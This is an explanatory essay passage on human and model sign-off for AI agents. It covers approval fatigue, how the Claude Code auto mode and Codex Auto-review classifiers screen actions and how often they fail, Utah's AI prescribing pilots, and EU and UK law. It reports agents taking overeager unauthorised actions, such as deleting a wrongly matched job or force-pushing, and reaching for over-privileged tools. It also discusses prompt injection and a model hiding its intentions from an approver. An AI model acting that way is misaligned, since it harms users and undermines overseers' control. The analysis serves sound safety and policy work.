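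*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 80 cases the agent's actions went through automatically. Some users had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them per session.

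Many users already let coding agents run commands without asking, so for them the realistic alternative to a model's approval is no approval. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users among OpenAI's own staff let the coding agent run any command beginning with "python", which amounts to letting it run almost anything.

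### Fatigue and deference

People who answer too many prompts stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Security analysts have a similar problem when they get so many alerts that they miss the few that matter. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and skipping review under time pressure. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, according to Anthropic data cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

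If attention runs out, asking a person about more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this with a simulated reviewer who catches a dangerous action with probability

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of prompts so far and $C$ is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $C=25$, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 prompts, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th prompt and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without any review.

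These results depend on the curve that Turan assumed, so a company can't use them to decide how many prompts to show. The real curve seems to start much lower, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If so, showing fewer prompts would help only a little. Running commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can affect, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. That would reduce 60 prompts to about 10, but a person who catches 17% of dangerous commands at the tenth prompt would still approve most of them.

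A rested person can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when their own judgement or other evidence contradicts it. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against this. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

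Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, directly tested deference to an AI agent. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, and again for the recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

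Most participants didn't seem to notice how much the agent had influenced them. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't an error. But the agent's randomly assigned preference determined most of the analysis, so the human judgement was hardly an independent check. The same could happen with plans, because the agent both writes the plan and argues for it. A 39% rejection rate therefore doesn't show that users reject the right plans.

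### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and has changed it several times since. On every plan, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through up to three steps, with some exceptions at each.

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow or forbid particular commands, or require a prompt. Auto mode sets aside rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
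2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, then go ahead without review. The user can usually inspect and undo such edits later.
3. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a separate model that decides whether the action may run.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the classifier worked at launch. It first ran as a fast filter that answered only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that passed the filter ran. If the filter flagged an action, the same model received the same material again with instructions to reason carefully, and this second answer was final. Most actions passed the filter, so the reasoning step was rarely needed.

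The classifier has to determine what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it serves the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode would block this, and by default it also blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved. Another agent's approval therefore wouldn't be enough in the discount-code example.

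Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and a file of project instructions, but deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls. An explanation could mislead the classifier with a false claim that the user had already approved something, and a result could include a web page with hostile instructions. Another program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

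Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. A classifier that also received the agent's messages and tool results did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. A drawback of the chosen arrangement is that if the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

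Human approvers lack this protection from persuasion. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial, the analysts read the agent's full argument for its preferred option.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and has to find a safer way to continue or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. In an unattended run, nobody can answer those prompts. At launch, such a run ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the action doesn't run but Claude now keeps working.

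Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. That may be a drawback, since agents in several tests already asked too few questions or the wrong ones. The classifier can stop dangerous commands but isn't meant to catch a harmless command that implements the wrong feature.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions. The first was a sample of real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second consisted of real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The third consisted of synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

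| Check | False rejections, 10,000 real actions | False acceptances, 52 overeager actions | False acceptances, 1,000 attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it rests on about nine misses among only 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9–30%. The true rate could also lie outside this range, because the set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to notice too. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added many rules, so the current version may do better.

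The reasoning step greatly reduces false rejections but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would block about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones on average. With the reasoning step, auto mode would block 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones. The reasoning step is therefore worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. If a needless block wastes 30 seconds, the break-even point is about six and a half hours of lost time, and losing a production database could easily do more harm than that.

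However, the filter alone would hardly be usable. With a false rejection rate of 8.5%, an agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and the user would have to answer prompts again. With a rate of 0.4%, the agent would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a code branch. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Under the current rules, "you can force-push" isn't enough, and the user must also name the branch.

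Users have an advantage in these cases because they know what they meant, while a model has to infer it from a few messages. People had little chance to use this advantage in the 1,053-tester trial, because the commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and intends it for people who would otherwise skip the prompts.

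### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval for anything beyond that, such as using the network. With Auto-review, a separate agent gives or refuses this approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions based on OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
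- 720 needed approval to go beyond it, and in manual mode each would have interrupted the user.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

The user therefore had to answer three questions instead of 720. Most of this reduction came from the sandbox, which let almost 93% of the actions run without review. The proportions would differ with other tasks or sandbox settings. They also measure interruptions rather than safety, because the example doesn't show whether all 713 approvals were right. A person who gets three questions may read them more carefully than one who gets 720, but Trębacz and colleagues don't test this.

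In a separate test, Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also approved 99.1% of real, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. The other 0.9% aren't necessarily false rejections, because tired users may have approved some actions they should have refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives the same reason for caution about systems that learn from users' past approvals.

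Whether an action is safe may not have a single right answer. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers. It called 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. A company that tunes an approver has to choose whose risk tolerance it should follow.

The two products differ in what they review and what they let the approver read. The details for Codex come from OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*.

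| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the model's review | reading, edits in the project folder, actions that narrow user rules allow | actions that the sandbox permits |
| What the approver receives | user's messages, most tool calls, project instructions | user's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and results |
| What the approver doesn't receive | agent's explanations, results of tool calls | agent's hidden reasoning |
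| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens at the limit | user gets prompts again | Codex ends the current turn |

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree most about what evidence the approver should see. OpenAI's approver can read the results of tool calls and look things up, though it rarely does the latter, so it could check who owns "job abc123" before the agent deletes it. But it also reads the agent's account of its work and any text the agent has found, which gives it more chances to be wrong for the reasons that worried Anthropic. The published error rates don't show which design is better, because Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 real actions, whereas OpenAI's test used synthetic ones, which may be easier to recognise.

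Both companies use a separate model call for approval, even though one model could in principle do the work and approve it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat approval as one more obstacle. A separate approver has a narrower task, and its developers can test and improve it without changing the agent.

Codex and Claude Code also differ in how far a user can override a denial. In Claude Code, a user can leave auto mode and approve the action by hand. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of an action that Auto-review has denied. Auto-review receives that approval but can still refuse the retry if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. A model that replaces the person who signs off can therefore also refuse something that person wants.

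### Harm in ordinary use

The trial used planted commands, so it can't show how much harm occurs in practice. Anthropic therefore examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

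Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found that the rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

These percentages aren't rates of harm across all sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example, those sessions will lower its percentage without making it any safer. Suppose a session in auto mode is $k$ times as likely to trigger a flag as one with manual approval. The rate of detected harm across all sessions is then lower in auto mode only if

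$$2.4\,k<6.3,\quad\text{that is,}\quad k<2.6.$$

Anthropic doesn't report $k$, or the number of sessions in each group.

Users also chose their own mode. People who work on production systems may prefer manual approval, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. But auto mode sessions may be longer, with more chances to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse. The result supports the trial, but only an experiment that randomly assigned users to a mode could show that auto mode caused the difference. The same problem affects another Anthropic figure, that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

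In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps for several types of account. Its published evidence on auto mode covers only Claude Code. Code usually has version control and tests to limit the damage from a bad approval, but emails and payments often have no similar safeguards.

### A check without guarantees

One objection to both systems is that a model that usually blocks dangerous actions can't guarantee it will block them all. The chance of a miss also grows with the number of dangerous actions, as it does over repeated rounds of review. If the model misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 84%.

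Neither company disputes this. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like Auto-review to provide deterministic guarantees. They see it as a compromise that gives up some predictability to judge actions that no rule anticipated. They also warn that it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

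Their main reply is that the alternatives are worse. Manual approval ensures only that somebody clicked, and in Anthropic's trial most people approved a dangerous command. That reply is convincing for users who have stopped reading approval prompts or turned them off, but much less so for a team that rarely asks a person to approve anything and gives that person time to look.

Users can combine a model's review with protections that don't depend on a model's judgement. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any push. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the restriction may be lost if that message is removed. Anthropic's documentation therefore recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen, because such a rule applies in every mode. OpenAI likewise combines Auto-review with sandboxing, separate identities for agents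 and monitoring when it runs long-lived agents internally.

A model's mistakes also affect more people than a person's. A user who misreads a prompt usually harms only their own project, but if the default classifier consistently misclassifies a certain kind of request, the error affects every user who makes that request. A company can, however, correct the classifier for everyone at once, which is not possible with users' inattention. Adversarial tests by the companies and by outsiders, including the independent *Measuring the Permission Gate*, have found dangerous actions that these systems let through.

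The software developer Simon Willison accepts that approval by a model is better than constant human confirmation. However, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial still got past auto mode, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. A mistake by the approver, whether a person or a model, then matters less.

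## Where is it sensible to let agents decide without sign-off?

Willison prefers to keep agents away from dangerous tools, which rules out a whole class of actions at once. An organisation can also grant authority by class. It can sort decisions into types, such as reformatting a file or refunding a customer, and decide in advance which types an agent may handle alone.

### Five questions about a class of decisions

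Suppose a class of decisions goes wrong at a rate $e_a$ when the agent decides alone and $e_h$ when a person has to sign off. If each error causes a loss $L$ and each sign-off costs $c$, the agent should decide alone when

$$(e_a-e_h)\,L<c.$$

Designers rarely know all four numbers, but five questions give a rough idea of them:

- Can anyone check the result? If a test or a later event shows whether the decision was right, the organisation can measure $e_a$ and notice when it rises.
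- Can anyone undo it? An error that someone notices and reverses within an hour has a small $L$.
- How large is the worst loss, and who bears it? An average hides rare disasters, and a company may give too little weight to losses that fall on other people.
- Is the mandate clear? If nobody has settled what a right decision would be, the agent is making policy as well as applying it.
- Would a person in fact decide better? If not, $e_h$ is no lower than $e_a$, and the sign-off only adds cost.

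High stakes justify a sign-off only if the person giving it is reliable, just as when an agent asks a single question. That reliability can't be assumed, since most of the testers in Anthropic's trial approved a dangerous command. Where the stakes are high and neither the agent nor the person is reliable, it makes more sense to arrange a better review or remove the option.

### Formatting, merging, refunding and rejecting

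The table applies the questions to four decisions.

| | Formatting code | Merging to a live system | Issuing a refund | Rejecting a job applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check it? | yes, a program can | partly, with tests and monitoring | mostly, against the order record | hardly ever |
| Can anyone undo it? | at once | the code, but not always its effects | sometimes | rarely, once someone else has the job |
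| Worst loss | some wasted time for developers | an outage or lost data for every customer | many wrong payments by the shop | unfair exclusion of a whole group of applicants |
| Is the mandate clear? | yes, with a style guide | only if the specification is | yes, in standard cases | seldom |
| Would a person do better? | no | yes, with time and knowledge of the code | in unusual cases | uncertain |
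| Sensible arrangement | agent alone | agent alone for low-risk changes | agent grants small refunds | a person decides |

Formatting changes are an easy case for letting agents decide without sign-off, because a program can compare the code's structure before and after and confirm that only the layout differs. An ordinary formatting program can do the whole job, so a model's judgement adds little.

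Merging is harder to classify because a merge can release anything from a spelling correction to a new payment system. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approval only for certain file paths is one way to separate these cases. A team can also reduce the worst loss by releasing each change to 1% of customers first and reversing it automatically if errors increase. This works only if the monitoring detects the kind of error the change causes. A monitor that counts crashes would miss the bad fix for the discount bug, and reversing the merge later would not return the customers' money.

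For refunds, the formula gives a dollar limit. If the agent wrongly grants 2% of requests and a human review costs $2.50, review saves money only on refunds above $125, even if the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the limit rises to $250. These limits assume that errors are unrelated, but a customer who finds a story that always convinces the agent can use it again and tell others, so the shop also needs a daily limit on the agent's total refunds.

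Whether an agent needs sign-off can also depend on what it decides. A shop could let its agent grant small refunds alone but pass every refusal to a person. A wrongly granted refund costs the shop money, while a wrong refusal costs the customer, who may not know how to appeal.

Job applications do not meet most of the criteria for letting an agent decide without sign-off. An employer finds out how the people it hires perform but not how rejected applicants would have performed, so it cannot tell from its records which rejections were wrong. An agent might do better on average than human recruiters, who also have biases, but if many employers use the same model, its mistakes could shut the same person out of all of them. Letting the agent invite people to interviews but not reject anyone doesn't solve this, because if it invites 20 of 500 applicants and nobody reads the other applications,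 it has in effect rejected 480 people.

### What users already delegate

People let agents make more decisions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code sessions and about a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers built. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

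Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since a user who approves every step can object at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start.

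Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. It asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude may therefore have failed to ask for some of the information it needed, as agents often did in the tests of whether they would ask.

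Among the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. This is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so the complex tasks had less oversight, though their errors are probably harder to spot.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the risk adds up over a long task. If irreversible calls were spread at random, a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can test, compare and reverse the work. We can't tell from these figures whether users would delegate as much in law or medicine, where checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

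Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the study, but that default has since changed. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that now use auto mode. Anthropic published the interviews to promote the feature, so they don't represent typical users, but the exceptions the engineers make are informative. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all coding. Zhou's team leaves agents running overnight on problems with a numerical measure of success, which lets the agents check their progress. But when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, Zhou checks each review before it goes out.

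At the payroll company Gusto, Chad Kunsman switches out of auto mode and verifies each tool call when working on production infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three engineers delegate work that they can check or reverse, and keep control where a mistake would affect colleagues, customers or a live system.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

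An organisation that doesn't know how often an agent errs can start with full review and relax it as evidence comes in. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions, in a one-year pilot that Nolla Health announced in October 2026. An AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't seen a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system analyses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. It doesn't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. These restrictions keep the worst possible harm small and make clear what the system may decide.

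Physicians check less as the pilot grows. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, quotes the company's plan.

| Patients | Physicians' role | Evidence this can supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | how often physicians agree with the AI | what happens when nobody checks first |
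| Up to 500 | a physician reviews every case afterwards | harm from prescriptions that took effect unchecked | rare or slow harm |
| Later patients | a physician reviews a sample, and every escalation or side effect | whether the error rate is rising | most individual errors |

ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples afterwards, but the plan Lund quotes calls for reviews at least weekly, and then a 10% sample each month. The timing determines how long a patient might use the wrong treatment before a physician notices.

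To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first 100 patients provide a fairly good test of agreement. If each receives one prescription, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of reaching the 95% threshold. A system with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports from earlier use, has a 21% chance of missing it. Both figures assume that physicians judge independently. If they see the AI's choice first, they may defer to it, as the analysts in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial did with their agent.

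The absence of serious adverse events among the first 100 patients is evidence about the AI and two physicians together, because the physicians can stop a harmful prescription. The AI's own decisions first take effect in the middle stage. If its prescriptions seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients. With 95% confidence, a perfect record over 500 patients rules out only rates above about 0.6%. That may be enough for an acne cream, because decades of use provide separate evidence of its safety, but it wouldn't be enough for a drug with dangerous interactions.

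Sampling can detect a general decline but offers little protection to individual patients. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample will contain one of them on average and has a 35% chance of containing none. Reviewing every reported side effect helps with errors that patients notice, but not with a treatment that fails to work without causing side effects.

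Whether an agent meets an agreement target can depend on how agreement is defined, as an earlier pilot in Utah shows. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients before the decision takes effect and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. But a commentary quoted by Human Progress gives 97%, the share in which at least one of two physicians agreed. Only the 97% figure would meet a 95% target like Nolla's. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, although an independent review has begun.

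The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers considered 31% of these escalations, or about 9% of all cases, too cautious. Physicians disagreed with the AI's recommendations in about 6% of all cases on Fierce Healthcare's count and 2% on the more generous one. That balance seems reasonable for a new system, since a needless appointment usually does less harm than a wrong renewal.

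The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it vets companies' safety plans before launch, that the system escalates automatically and that patients can ask for a human physician. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That phrase fairly describes sampling, and the objection is stronger for psychiatric drugs, which Doctronic can renew, than for acne creams.

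State permission also doesn't settle every legal question. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Where the law requires a person

European law already limits which decisions an organisation can delegate to agents. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusals of online credit applications and recruitment without human intervention. Formatting code and most small refunds would fall outside the rule, but rejecting a job applicant is a central case.

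The right has exceptions. An organisation can automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In these cases, a human must be able to reconsider the decision afterwards but need not sign it off beforehand. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewording that would let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

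An employer or a bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person issue the final decision. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the rule wouldn't cover the agency and the bank might be unable to explain how the score was produced.

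The same reasoning could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter. If the recruiter rejects nearly everyone below a certain rank without reading their applications, the ranking decides the outcome, even though the agent's formal role is only to advise. The employer would then struggle to argue that a person made the decision.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule but gives more detail on what counts as human involvement. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator,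 expects reviewers to actively consider the case and to have the authority and competence to overrule the system. A manager who approves 500 rejections in ten minutes would probably not meet that standard.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Providers must enable the people overseeing these systems to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

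These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The GDPR still applies, so an employer can't treat the delay as permission to automate rejections.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers want to limit autonomy itself, whatever the kind of decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. They describe five levels of system. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it selects tools and their inputs; and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue. At the fifth, it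 writes and runs new code beyond constraints that people set in advance.

Up to the fourth level of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues compared benefits and risks for values including safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but it also lets errors compound and gives attackers more to exploit. The researchers see no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy that would justify the risks, and favour semi-autonomous systems in which people can still say no.

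They cite a 1980 nuclear false alarm as a warning. Computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

How much this argument rules out depends on what counts as "constraints". Coding agents already write and run new code routinely. An agent that does this in a sandbox without network access stays within limits that people chose, but one that can change its own permissions may not. The argument is strong against agents that can change their own permissions, because a single mistake could disable the means of correcting them. It is much weaker against letting an agent format code or refund $20 without sign-off, since people can withdraw that authority at any time. Risk also rises with autonomy, but that doesn't show that the risk exceeds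 the benefit for every decision.

The false alarm also supports human checks in which the reviewer has separate sources of evidence and a strong reason to look at them, as the people involved did. Someone who sees only a command and an "approve" button lacks both the evidence and the strong reason to look.

### Human-agent teams and nominal sign-off

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, would measure progress by how well agents work with people rather than by how independent they are. A person can correct false statements, explain an ambiguous goal and take over when the stakes are high. Zou and colleagues express the trade-off as

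$$U=V\,S-C_h-C_e,$$

where $V$ is the value of a successful task, $S$ the success rate, $C_h$ the cost of human involvement and $C_e$ the cost of errors. The right amount of involvement is whatever makes $U$ largest.

Zou and colleagues use this formula to answer three objections to human involvement. Human time is expensive, but serious errors can cost more. Waiting for a person causes delay, but the agent can do most subtasks alone and ask only at critical points. People's feedback can be wrong, but it often contains knowledge the agent lacks. The researchers also accept that the best amount of human involvement will fall as agents improve. They judged in 2025 that this amount was still substantial, so it needs to be measured again for each kind of work.

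The formula also shows that a sign-off isn't worthwhile if the reviewer corrects too few failures. Suppose a task is worth 100, an agent alone succeeds 90% of the time and each failure costs 200. Then $U=90-20=70$. A careful reviewer who corrects 80% of the failures, at a cost of 5 per task, raises $U$ to $98-5-4=89$. If the reviewer corrects only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the review adds 4.1 but still costs 5, so $U$ falls to 69.1, slightly below what the agent achieves alone.

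A nominal sign-off does more harm if it displaces a better safeguard. Suppose automated tests would have led the agent to correct half of the failures, which would raise $U$ to 85 if running the tests subtracts almost nothing from it. A team that skips the tests because "a person approves everything" gets at most 74.1. Nominal sign-off can therefore be worse than none, but no experiment has measured how often teams make this mistake, so it hasn't been shown to be worse in general.

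In a related argument about regulation, Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require approval of every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends focusing on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its reasoning fits the evidence on approval fatigue. The argument applies best to long series of small actions. It applies less well to rejecting an applicant, a single decision with a large effect on one person, because monitoring the average result does little for someone the agent wrongly turned away.

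Another argument for human involvement is accountability. Zou and colleagues point out that responsibility is easier to assign when a person supervises the agent. But the person who clicked "approve" may have lacked the time or information to judge the case, and blaming them does not fix the cause of the error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) instead makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system, and bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. Nolla is therefore responsible for a bad prescription whether or not a physician reviewed it.

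When a decision needs a person's sign-off, an employer or hospital has to give that person enough time, independent evidence and real power to refuse. A recruiter should be able to read the application before seeing the agent's recommendation, and to overrule the recommendation without having to justify the delay. If an employer can't provide that for 500 applicants, adding an approval button won't make the agent's rejections acceptable. The employer would do better to use the agent for scheduling interviews and answering applicants' questions, and to shorten the list another way.

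## What keeps an agent's authority within limits?

An agent permitted to grant only small refunds may still be able to grant large ones unless the organisation enforces the limit. The table lists six common ways to do this.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of permitted actions | the agent uses a more powerful tool than the task needs | wrong use of a permitted action |
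| A credential that only a separate program holds | the agent acts without the required approval | any other route to the same effect |
| Limits on spending and time | small errors add up, or a run goes on for hours | one serious error within the limit |
| Separate agents for doing and passing work | an agent approves its own mistakes | mistakes that both agents make |
| Delayed or reversible effects | an error that someone can catch soon afterwards | errors nobody notices in time |
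| A way for a person to halt the run | harm continues after someone has noticed it | harm done before anyone notices |

### Tools, credentials and budgets

Agents often pick a more powerful tool than they need, especially after a setback. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had wider powers than it required. The other three sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to their narrower powers, such as a lost connection. Six models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of tasks while a narrower one was still untried. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 tasks. It chose the more powerful tool first in only five of them, and in 35 it had already tried two narrower tools.

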